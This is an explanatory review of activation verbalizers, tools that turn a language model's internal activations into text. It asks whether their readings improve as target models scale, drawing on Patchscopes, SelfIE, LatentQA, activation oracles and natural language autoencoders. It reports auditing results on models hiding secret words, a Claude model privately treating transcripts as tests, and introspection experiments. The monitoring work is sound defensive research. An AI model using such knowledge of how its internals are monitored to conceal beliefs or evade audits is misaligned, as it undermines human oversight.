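# Do activation verbalizers improve as the models they interpret become more capable?

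## What is an activation verbalizer, and what would it mean for one to improve with the model?

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes in the internal activations of another language model and describes them, or answers questions about them, in ordinary language. Activations are long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. Researchers build verbalizers mainly to audit models by checking for knowledge or suspicions that never show in their written output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used one before releasing its model Claude Opus 4.6. The verbalizer's descriptions indicated that the model represented its situation as a test in transcripts where its text never mentioned being tested.

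The verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the model under study, so a more capable model comes with a more capable verbalizer. Whether the readings also get better is an open empirical question. It is hard to answer because several things grow at once and "better" has more than one meaning.

### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of some dozens of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which carries information between token positions, so that the vector at "bank" can pick up something from "river" earlier in the sentence. It also has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the incoming vector and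 overwrite nothing. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its value after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector (its embedding) and the two terms in the sum are the contributions of layer $k$.

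An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position, so a prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 40 layers yields 4,000 activations. Information in these models flows only forwards through the text, so the activation at the last token can reflect the whole prompt, while the one at the first token reflects only that token. Most verbalizers work on activations from the middle layers or somewhat later ones.

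### How a vector gets into a prompt

A language model normally accepts only text, so researchers need a way to give it a vector. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses placeholder tokens. The verbalizer's prompt gives the number of the layer the activations came from, then one placeholder (a question mark) per activation, then a question. For three activations from layer 18 of a model that has processed a film review, the prompt would be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

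The verbalizer processes this prompt like any other text up to the end of its second layer. There the researchers step in. At each placeholder position $i$ they add the activation $v_i$ to the vector $h_i$ already in place:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \cdot \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The double bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing $v_i$ by its own length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by $\|h_i\|$ gives it the same length as $h_i$, the vector it is added to. For an example with two numbers instead of thousands, if $h_i$ is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation of (0, 200) is scaled down to (0, 1), then up to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). An activation of (0, 2) would give the same sum. Activations from different layers differ in scale, and norm-matching lets the verbalizer receive them all at the same strength, but it also removes any information in the activation's length. The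 later layers then process the altered prompt as usual, and the verbalizer writes its answer after the question.

Karvonen and colleagues chose to add the activation to the placeholder's vector because, when they overwrote that vector instead, the vectors at those positions grew as much as 100,000-fold in length during training. In their work with Claude Haiku 3.5, however, they overwrote it, using a constant scale. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inserted the activation earlier, in place of the placeholder's embedding. These engineering choices are small, but they differ between models that a reader might want to compare.

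The game of Taboo illustrates the procedure. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task). Each copy gives hints about one secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever writing it. The researchers gave a copy the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and it replied without revealing the word. From that run they kept the activation halfway through the copy's layers at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, after the copy had processed the whole demand but before it produced a reply. They injected this vector into the verbalizer's prompt and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" The verbalizer's answer counts as correct if it matches the copy's secret word.

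The verbalizer in this experiment came from the original Gemma model, and its training included no activations from the fine-tuned copies. The secret word occurs nowhere in the prompt either, so a correct answer has to come from the vector or from luck. (It was correct 21% of the time when the researchers injected the activations of the entire prompt, and noticeably more often with the single vector.)

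### Three families of verbalizer

Untrained verbalizers rely on abilities that a model already has. The best known method is Patchscopes, from 2024; SelfIE, from the same year, is similar. A typical Patchscopes prompt is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever comes next, and the researcher replaces the vector at the final question mark with the activation of interest. If this works, the model continues with a word for what the activation holds. Barez and colleagues note that the model was never trained on inserted vectors, so its internal state can fall outside the range it handles well, and the description may lose or distort part of the content.

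LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals with that problem by fine-tuning the verbalizer on examples that each combine an activation, a question about it and the right answer. In one example, the target (the model whose activations the verbalizer interprets) has processed an instruction to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris", and the verbalizer learns to answer a question about how the assistant will write. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles are a more general version trained on more varied data. They learn from 64,000 examples about system prompts (the standing instructions given to a chatbot), 336,000 yes-or-no questions from seven text-classification datasets, and 600,000 exercises in supplying the words just before or just after the activation. These exercises need no human labels, so researchers can produce as many as they like. For the other questions,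 researchers must already know the answers, which limits what they can train on.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no questions at all. An NLA consists of two models, both of which start from the target. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a passage of text, and a reconstructor (a copy of the target cut off at the layer in question) turns the text back into a vector $\hat h$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tune both on summaries of the target's input, since without this step the verbalizer produces nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for passages from which the reconstructor gets close to the original. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

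$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even legible. The summaries at the start and a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary output keep the text in readable English.

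### What can grow

Four things matter for the trend: the target model's size in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), its generation (how recent its design and training are), the verbalizer's size, and the data and compute used to train the verbalizer. The target's size and generation should be considered separately because a small recent model can outperform a much larger old one.

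Most of these change together when the verbalizer is matched, meaning that it starts as a copy of its target. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a typical setup, in which the activations come from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and both halves of the NLA also start from Qwen3-8B. Moving this setup to a larger and newer model would change the size and generation of both the target and the verbalizer at once. A better score might then come from activations that encode things more plainly, from a better verbalizer, or from both. Comparing a small and a large model from the same release holds generation roughly constant, but the target and verbalizer still grow together. In an NLA the reconstructor grows as well, and FVE depends on it as much as on the verbalizer.

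Comparisons across models have only partly held the verbalizers' training fixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on the same mixture of about a million examples, but compute rose with model size, from about 10 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for Qwen3-8B to 90 hours on the newer H200 for the Llama model. Their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 also used a different prompt format, took activations from one layer instead of three, and was trained by updating all the model's weights instead of a small add-on set. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their three NLAs, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, had different training budgets and are not a controlled comparison across scale.

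Some designs do separate these quantities. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) interprets the directions that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into separate features, finds inside a model. For directions from a different model, it adds an adapter that maps them into the verbalizer's space. The target can then change while the verbalizer stays fixed, although the quality of the mapping becomes a new unknown. With Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues instead kept the target and verbalizer fixed and increased the training set from 400,000 examples to a million. This isolates the effect of data but doesn't test newer targets.

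### Three meanings of "improves"

In the simplest sense, a verbalizer improves if its accuracy rises on a fixed test. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, held seven classification tasks out of training, with questions such as whether a headline is about China or whether a sentence has a plural subject. Such scores are easy to collect and plot against model size, but the target model changes while the questions stay fixed, and a larger model may store the same fact in a form that is easier to pick up. A high score may also be weak evidence about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full input text would probably do well on all of their tests.

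A stricter measure is the gain over text, which is the verbalizer's score minus the text-only baseline. The baseline is the score of a model that sees the target's input text but none of its activations. Suppose the verbalizer's accuracy rises from 70% to 85% between two generations while the baseline rises from 60% to 80%. The verbalizer has become more accurate, but its gain over text has halved, from 10 points to 5. The comparison is fair only if the text-only model is about as capable as the verbalizer, because a strong verbalizer would beat a weaker text-only model through better reasoning alone.

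Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes truths about the input, truths that the hidden state determines, and truths about the model's whole process, such as what it plans or intends. Monitoring activations can outperform monitoring the transcript only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. The Taboo experiment in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) involves such claims. Three fine-tuned copies of one base model received identical text, and a verbalizer trained only on the base model gave a different answer for each copy. A model working from the text alone could not have told the copies apart.

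The most demanding sense is a larger share of what the target represents: of everything that an activation encodes, how much does the description convey? Counting true statements will not settle this, because some are empty. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation. Denamganaï's remedy is to weight a statement $c$ by

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the fraction of activations of which the statement is true. With logarithms to base 2, the empty statement earns 0 bits, a statement true of half of all activations earns 1, and one true of a single activation in 1,024 earns 10. That takes care of the description. The other half of the ratio, the total that the activation encodes, remains unknown, since nobody has a full inventory of what any language model represents.

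FVE is the closest proxy for this share, but a rough one. It measures how much of the vector's variation the text preserves, and a detail that matters a lot to an auditor may account for very little of that variation. In Denamganaï's own experiment on one released NLA, the explanations always fit their own activation better than explanations of other activations did, but hardly better than versions of the same explanations with one claim made false.

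These measures can disagree. Of the three Claude NLAs, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE but the best scores on four out of five tests. Or suppose, in the weighted units above, that the older target model encodes 1,000 bits at some position and its verbalizer conveys 100, while the newer model encodes 3,000 and its verbalizer conveys 200. The newer description is twice as informative, but the share of information conveyed falls from 10% to under 7%.

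### Why some researchers expect improvement and others doubt it

Verbalizers might improve with the model because a matched verbalizer starts with the target's vocabulary, knowledge and reasoning skill, and possibly some familiarity with how the target encodes information internally. Barez and colleagues discuss this as the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model can reach facts about its own computation that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. They note that verbalizers built from the target usually work better than those built from another model, which suggests that fine-tuning may bring out an existing ability. They also report counter-evidence, including a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting for the randomness of their output) no better than they predicted that of other models.

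*Scalable end-to-end interpretability*, an Alignment Forum essay, gives another reason for optimism. If researchers train an assistant on a task that it can't do well without information about a model's internals, and keep adding data and compute, the assistant should approach a complete understanding in the limit of large data and large models. This conjecture doesn't include a rate of improvement, which matters if the target models are growing too.

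Verbalizers may still fall behind the models they interpret. A more capable model probably has more going on at each position, such as intermediate steps of reasoning, and Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models do and what people understand about how they do it may widen with scale. Under the superposition hypothesis, which is influential but unproven, a model packs far more features into an activation than the activation has numbers, so the vector's width sets no simple limit on its content. Some of those features may correspond to concepts for which people have no words, and a verbalizer that writes English has to paraphrase them or leave them out. Length also limits what an explanation can convey, and the NLA explanations in the work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run to fewer than 500 tokens. These doubts are compatible with the argument from inheritance, because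 verbalizers may get better at describing activations while the amount to describe grows even faster.

A stronger verbalizer can also draw inferences that a weaker one can't, and wrongly report them as the target's beliefs. In a post on activation oracles, Anthropic gives the example of a target that has registered various hints that a user is Irish but hasn't combined them into that conclusion. A capable verbalizer might combine the hints itself and report a belief that the target never formed. An accuracy test would mark the answer correct because the user is Irish.

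## Do untrained verbalizers read larger models better?

Untrained verbalizers seem the simplest way to test the effect of scale, because differences in verbalizer training can't explain differences in their performance. The few published comparisons disagree. In one model family, the smaller model gave better descriptions. In another, the largest model scored highest, but its lead nearly disappeared when the researchers excluded answers in the wrong format. In a 2025 experiment with nine Claude models, the most capable ones did best, though the results also depended on how readily each model took part.

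### How Patchscopes and SelfIE work

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure with two prompts. A researcher might use it to test whether the activation for "United States" can be used to retrieve the name of the country's largest city.

1. The target model processes a source prompt, such as a sentence from Wikipedia that mentions the United States. The researcher picks a position $i$ (the token "States") and a layer $\ell$, and saves the activation $h_i^\ell$.
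2. A mapping $f$ may transform the activation. If the verbalizer is the same model as the target, $f$ usually leaves the activation as it is. If the two models differ, researchers can fit a mapping from one to the other.
3. The verbalizer processes a second prompt, "The largest city in x", up to a chosen layer $\ell^*$.
4. At position $i^*$, the placeholder "x", the researcher overwrites the verbalizer's own vector. The verbalizer then runs its remaining layers and continues the text.

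In symbols, with a bar over vectors that belong to the verbalizer's run, the replacement is

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell)$$

Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the second prompt the "target prompt", although the verbalizer is the model that reads it. Researchers can change what they ask the verbalizer by changing this prompt. For example, replacing the repetition pattern with a list of names and short descriptions leads the verbalizer to describe whatever the activation refers to.

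The verbalizer isn't given the source text, so anything specific to that text has to come from the activation. But its later layers can add knowledge that the activation doesn't contain, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. If the activation holds only "United States", a verbalizer that has learned some geography can still answer "New York City". This matters for any comparison across model sizes, because larger models usually store more facts.

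*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024), introduced at about the same time, uses an ordinary request instead of a pattern. The user's message consists of five placeholders, and the reply begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The researchers overwrite all five placeholders with the same activation at layer 3, and the model completes the summary.

Models tend to keep writing after they have run out of content, so Chen and colleagues also score each word of the answer for relevance. For word $t_i$, the score is

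$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

where $I$ is the prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the answer so far and $h$ is the inserted activation. Take the answer "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", and suppose the model gives "Mount" a probability of 0.80 with the activation and 0.01 without it. The score is 0.79, so the word depends on the activation. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.95 with the activation and 0.94 without it, its score is 0.01. The model would have written it after "popular tourist" anyway.

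### What the 2024 experiments found

Both papers tested models released between 2021 and 2023, so their scores are little evidence of how well current models perform. The scores are still useful because two of the tests compare models of different sizes from the same family.

The baselines in the table are lenses and probes. The logit lens applies a model's final output step to an earlier activation to see which next word the model would predict from it. The tuned lens adds a fitted correction. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property from activations.

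| Method and task | Models | Result | Baseline | More than one size per family? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes: predict the target's next word from an earlier layer | LLaMA-2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B, Pythia 12B | Better than both baselines from layer 10 upwards, by up to 98% | Logit lens, tuned lens | No |
| Patchscopes: state a fact about a subject (12 tasks) | GPT-J 6B | 18% to 92%, depending on the task | Probe: 5% to 76% | No |
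| Patchscopes: describe a named person, place or thing | Vicuna 7B and 13B, Pythia 6.9B and 12B | Pythia 6.9B beats Pythia 12B | None | Yes |
| Patchscopes: repair two-step reasoning (46 questions) | Vicuna 13B | 50% | 20% for a plain prompt, 36% with "Let's think step by step" | No |
| SelfIE: state of an object in a text game | LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 60% to 80%, higher for later layers | Similar to a probe trained on 100 examples | No |
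| SelfIE: same task, three sizes | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, 13B and 70B | 70B best, but similar accuracy among answers in the right format | None | Yes |

The next-word test covers four models, but ranking them would show little about the effect of scale because they differ in much more than size. For example, Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens and LLaMA-2 on 2 trillion.

The test of facts used only GPT-J, and its scoring would make it hard to compare model sizes even if someone repeated it on larger models. An answer counts as correct if it appears for at least one choice of insertion layer, so a model with more layers gets more attempts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also kept only facts that the model could state when given the question as plain text, so each model would be tested on a different set of questions, and the text-only baseline is 100% by construction. The probe is also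 a weak point of comparison, since half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples to train and test it on.

The first real comparison of model sizes uses descriptions of named entities. The researchers took 200 well-known and 200 obscure names, extracted the activation at the last token of each name from the first ten layers, and measured how much wording the verbalizer's description shared with Wikipedia's. The descriptions become more specific in later layers. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B produced "Country in the United Kingdom" from the first two layers, a description of a royal title from layers 4 and 5, and a description of Diana, including her dates and marriage, from layer 6. The dates probably come more from the verbalizer's knowledge of Diana than from the activation.

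The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model outperformed the 12-billion-parameter one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the larger model may be biased towards producing output over resolving what its input refers to, but they don't test this. They treat Pythia as an exception to the pattern in Vicuna, which implies that the larger Vicuna did better, but they plot those scores without giving the numbers. So Vicuna probably improved with size and Pythia got worse, though the larger model in each family was less than twice the size of the smaller one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also found that inserting activations from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B generally improved the descriptions.

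Some failures in this test are unrelated to what the activation contains. When the researchers inserted an activation for "Paris Hilton" at layer 7 or later, Vicuna 13B began to describe the letter "x" as a placeholder or a variable. The early layers had already processed the placeholder, and traces of it remained available to the rest of the computation. A model's score can therefore depend on how well a particular prompt and insertion layer suit it.

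SelfIE covers a wider range of model sizes. Chen and colleagues generated 12,900 examples from a text-based adventure game, each involving an object in a particular state, such as a closed wooden door. They took the activation at the last mention of the door and had the model choose between "closed" and "open". With LLaMA-2-Chat 70B, they report recovering 60% to 80% of the information about the object's state. However, these figures are accuracy on a two-option choice, where guessing would give about 50%.

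The 7B and 13B models scored lower. Much of the gap came from answers that named neither option, which made up 27.17% of responses from the 7B model, 17.68% from the 13B model and 3.84% from the 70B model. Among the remaining answers, accuracy was similar at all three sizes. If each model were right 75% of the time when it picked one of the two options, overall accuracy would be 55% for the 7B model, 62% for the 13B model and 72% for the 70B model, a 17-point rise due to formatting alone, with no difference in reading ability.

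However, the filter may have inflated the smaller models' scores. If a model tends to stray from the question when it can't make sense of an activation, removing those answers removes its hardest cases. Chen and colleagues say only that poor instruction-following might explain the gap. Their result is best taken as a warning that a larger model can gain a lot on such a test by answering in the right form.

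### Does a method without training carry over to newer models?

Chen and colleagues write that SelfIE needs no training or data collection and is therefore compatible with current and future advances in language models. This makes it convenient, since anyone with access to a new model's activations can try it at once, whereas a trained verbalizer usually needs another round of training. It doesn't show that SelfIE's answers will be more accurate on the new model, or even as accurate. Researchers would need to run the same test on successive models and choose the settings afresh for each. Insertion before layer 20 generally worked best in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but a model with a different design may need a different range.

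Karvonen and colleagues provide some evidence from newer models, using untrained verbalizers as a baseline for their activation oracles. The untrained models scored close to chance across seven held-out classification tasks. The study included Llama-3.3-70B, which is as large as the biggest model in the SelfIE experiments and more recent. Using a large, newer model was therefore not enough to make the untrained approach work in this setting.

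They attribute the result mainly to the format of the prompt and doubt that the models are fundamentally incapable of the task. This is plausible because the baseline, though labeled "PatchScopes", is the original model given the oracle's prompt. The oracle was trained on prompts containing a row of question marks, but that row gives an untrained model none of the help that a repeated pattern or a half-finished sentence would.

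Another of their experiments fits this explanation. In an audit of models that other training had led to give bad advice, such as recommending risky investments, they compared their oracle with an existing tool that combines Patchscopes with steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output). An auditing agent scored about 2 out of 5 with either tool, roughly the score for naming the subject of the bad advice. But the existing tool needed around 100 trial outputs per task to tune the steering strength. Because that tool also uses steering, we can't tell how much Patchscopes contributed, but the result suggests that untrained methods can be useful after careful tuning.

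The untrained baseline also did poorly on a harder test, PersonaQA. The target models had learned invented biographies of 100 people, and the verbalizer had to name a person's favourite food or sport from activations for the prompt "My name is" followed by the person's name. The untrained open models were right about 5% of the time. The target models answered more than 80% of such questions when asked directly, so their weights contained the knowledge. But it may not have been present in those activations, because the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

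### Claude models and injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) of Anthropic changed activations in several generations of Claude while each model was answering and tested whether it could report the change. The test is related to Patchscopes, which instead moves an activation into a separate prompt.

To get a vector for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half of the trials. While adding the vector, Lindsey asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the concept and reported the injection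 before first mentioning that concept, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own output.

| Models | Reports the injection and names the concept | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | About 20% of trials | 0 in 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 3.7, 3.5 (new) and 3; Haiku 3.5 and 3; Opus 3 | Less often, with no strong link to capability | 0 in 100 |
| "Helpful-only" variants | Varies; well above the false-positive rate for Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 | High for some |
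| Base models (before post-training) | No better than the false-positive rate | Fairly high |

Lindsey plots the rates for the seven models in the second row but doesn't state them. The 20% is a best case, since it comes from the layer and injection strength that worked best for each model. With 50 trials per setting, 20% is ten successes, with a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

The two most capable models did best, which fits the idea that this ability grows with general capability. Among the other models, Lindsey finds no such ordering, and Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 don't clearly beat the Claude 3 models. The models also differ in many ways, as Lindsey acknowledges, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size, generation and training methods.

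Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to matter a great deal. The base models had no net success at all. Some of the older production models were reluctant to do introspective exercises, and "helpful-only" variants, which share the same pretraining but learned not to refuse, did better. An older model's low score may therefore reflect its reluctance as much as its access to its own activations. Macar, Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They find no false positives across a variety of prompts, and detection is strongest when the model answers as its post-trained assistant character.

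Lindsey considers noticing the injection more remarkable than naming the concept, because a model injected with a strong vector tends to talk about that concept anyway. For reading activations, naming the concept matters more, because a researcher who inserts an activation already knows it is there and wants to learn its content. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models, which could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A rising detection rate would therefore be poor evidence that models are getting better at reading content.

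Lindsey's simpler prompts come closer to what a verbalizer does. When asked only "What are you thinking about?", with no mention of injected thoughts, Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept significantly more often than the older models did. In another test, Lindsey injected a word over an unrelated sentence and asked the models to name the word and, separately, to copy out the sentence. All the models performed well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 again did best. These results are the best evidence that newer models express the content of an activation more readily without special training. However, the vectors stood for single words, and Lindsey tuned the injection for each model. An ordinary activation is harder to describe because it may hold several things at once.

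This ability may not require a large model. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained DeepSeek-7B to report injected concepts, and the model could then identify "volcano", a concept absent from its training examples.

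## Do verbalizers trained to answer questions do better on larger models?

The best evidence that trained verbalizers improve with size comes from one model family. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained verbalizers for Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones predicted the right answers better. On a practical task that covered the three smaller sizes, most of the improvement came between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached or came close to a perfect score. The later activation oracles cover four models from four families, which differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute any gap between them to size. Better training data and settings have also raised scores considerably on a model of the same size.

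### How LatentQA trains its decoder

Pan and colleagues call the verbalizer a decoder. Its training data come from short dialogues with three parts. The control is an instruction, such as to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris". The stimulus is a later user message that gives the target a chance to follow the instruction but doesn't mention it. The completion is a reply that follows the instruction. In the hubris example, the user hesitates over ambitious goals, and the reply boasts about easily surpassing a goal. Other controls assign a persona or supply a passage for later questions.

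OpenAI's o1 model wrote the dialogues, including the replies, because it followed the controls better than the target models did. It also wrote questions and answers about each dialogue. Some questions require a description of the assistant's strategy, while others require an inference, such as how the assistant would respond to a stressed user.

The target processes the dialogue, and the decoder receives one of three sets of activations:

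- activations from the control itself
- activations from the stimulus, without those from the control
- activations from the stimulus and the completion, again without those from the control

When the researchers withhold the activations from the control instruction, the decoder has to rely on traces of that instruction in later activations. For example, it may infer from an activation in a harmless message about goals that the reply will be boastful.

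The decoder, a copy of the target, receives the activations at placeholder positions, followed by the question. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to make the right answer more probable. For an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, a question $q$ and activations $H$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, H)$$

A lower loss is better. A loss of 1.3 means that the decoder gives the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 27%, and a loss of 1.0 means about 37%.

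Training made a large difference at a fixed model size. Pan and colleagues asked about six kinds of fact, such as the currency of a country or the sport of an athlete, using activations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their trained decoder averaged 70%, compared with 32% for Patchscopes. They report that the decoder also beat linear probes by 32 points, and suggest that this is because a language model is more capable than a probe. But they took the probe scores from the original Patchscopes experiments, which used GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model. The comparison changes the model being interpreted as well as the method, so it's weak evidence that a more capable verbalizer reads activations better.

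### Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters

Pan and colleagues repeated the training on Llama models of four sizes, increasing the size of the target and the decoder together. Larger models had lower loss on questions about 500 new controls. The researchers conclude that the method will "straightforwardly improve with scale".

The trouble with using loss for this purpose is that larger language models are better at predicting text of almost any kind, including the phrasing of answers written by o1. Part of the improvement would probably remain if the decoder received no activations at all. A better measure would be the amount by which the activations reduce the loss:

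$$\Delta = L(\text{question only}) - L(\text{question and activations})$$

Suppose a small decoder's loss falls from 1.6 to 1.3 when it receives the activations, and a large decoder's falls from 1.2 to 0.95. The large decoder has the lower loss, but the activations reduce its loss by slightly less (0.25 against 0.30). The published curves show only the loss with activations.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles to predict the words before or after an activation, and the loss followed a very strong scaling law. They also caution that an oracle can achieve this by learning surface statistics of text, without improving meaningfully on tests of what it can read.

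Pan and colleagues also checked accuracy. In their test, a system prompt tells the target to pretend to be a well-known person or character, and the target then answers ordinary instructions. The decoder receives activations only from the user's part of the conversation, which is the same for every persona. It answers questions such as "What is the assistant's most famous discovery?", and GPT-4 uses its answers to pick the persona from a list of 25, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. There is an easy list that mixes scientists with fictional characters and political figures, such as Mickey Mouse and Cleopatra, and a hard list that contains only scientists. None of the personas appear in the decoder's training data.

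| Size of target and decoder | Easy list | Hard list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 30% | 12% |
| 3 billion | 96% | 88% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 92% |

Nearly all of this big improvement comes from the first increase in model size. Between 3 and 8 billion parameters, each score rises by 4 points, which is one persona out of 25. The scores are also so close to the maximum that they couldn't rise much further. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the size comparison includes only the loss.

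The smallest model's failure may come from a decoder that is bad at interpreting activations or a target that barely represents the persona. The decoder may also lack the knowledge to link Barbara McClintock to her famous discovery. The models' age is unlikely to explain the failure, because the 1B and 3B models belong to Llama 3.2, which was released after the 8B model.

The choice of layer could matter too. In a grid search, Pan and colleagues got the lowest loss by taking activations from layer 15 and inserting them at layer 0, and they report using this configuration for all their experiments. Layer 15 is about halfway up the 8B model, which has 32 layers. In the 1B model, which has 16 layers numbered from 0, it is the last layer, just before the model predicts the next word. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, it is less than a fifth of the way up. If they kept the setting fixed across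 sizes, the comparison favours the 3B and 8B models, and the collapse at 1B may be partly due to the choice of layer.

The persona test shows that the 8B decoder gets information from activations that isn't in the visible conversation. GPT-4, given the conversation without the system prompt, did 2.7 points worse than the decoder on the easy list and 18.7 points worse on the hard one. In one example, the target's answers suit either Alan Turing or Claude Shannon, since both worked on codebreaking, and the decoder gives more specific information about Shannon. But a text-only model could read the persona's name if it were also given the system prompt. Without equivalent figures for the 1B and 3B models, it's also unclear whether the decoder's advantage over GPT-4 grows with model size.

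A decoder for Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT, trained on the same data, scored 90% on the easy list and 80% on the hard one. It did slightly worse than the decoder for Llama-3.2-3B, although Gemma is larger and newer. The ordering by size within the Llama family therefore doesn't extend to this model, which has a different architecture.

### PersonaQA and the activation oracles

The persona test resembles the decoder's training, since both involve recovering an instruction given to the target. Barez and colleagues list the generalisability of what the decoder learns among LatentQA's main technical challenges. Karvonen and colleagues tested generalisation in activation oracles, using tasks far from the oracles' training data.

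One test that they ran on all four models (Gemma-2-9B-IT, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5) is PersonaQA, which uses the invented biographies. Other researchers devised it to find out whether a verbalizer does more than recover the target's input text and reason from that. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version in three steps:

1. They had a language model invent 100 people, each with a country, a sport and a favourite food, drink, music genre and board game. At this stage the details fit the names, so that Ahmed Hassan comes from Egypt and likes koshari.
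2. They shuffled each attribute among the 100 people. Ahmed Hassan might now come from Italy, like jollof rice and play cricket. This prevents the oracle from guessing the answer from the name.
3. They generated 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person and fine-tuned the target on all 50,000 texts.

The oracle then answers questions about Ahmed Hassan using activations from a prompt that contains only his name. The researchers trained the oracle on activations from the target before the target was fine-tuned on the biographies, so the oracle's training data contained none of the invented facts. Even recovering the input text perfectly would give the oracle only his name.

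Training on the full mixture raised accuracy for the open models from 5% to about 14%. Many attribute values belong to only three to five of the 100 people, so 5% is roughly what blind guessing would produce. The 14% is low but probably reflects real information in the activations. The highest achievable score is unclear, but in the work that introduced the test, linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset. The oracles for Qwen and Llama did better than the fine-tuned targets themselves on the yes-or-no questions that the targets struggle with.

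The 14% is little help in judging the effect of model size, because it covers all three open models, which range from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues chart each model separately but don't state its score. If the 14% is an average, the three scores could all be 14%, or they could be 10%, 10% and 22%.

Even a clear gap between the 70B Llama model and the two smaller models would be hard to interpret, because the training differed. The researchers ran Llama in 8-bit precision, a compressed number format that saves memory, and used batches of 64 examples instead of 16. Training on a million examples therefore updated the oracle's weights about 16,000 times, compared with about 63,000 for the smaller models. The researchers used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for all three models, and chose it by testing Gemma. The largest oracle may therefore have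 learned less from the same data.

The insertion layer also affected the models differently. Inserting activations after the first layer, as in LatentQA, instead of after the second did not significantly change the training loss of the Qwen and Gemma oracles. For Llama, it raised the loss and lowered accuracy by between 1% and 11% across three evaluations. If this also holds for the method of Pan and colleagues, their loss curve may understate how well a 70B decoder can do. More generally, a setting can hide or exaggerate an improvement with size, depending on whether it suits small or large models better.

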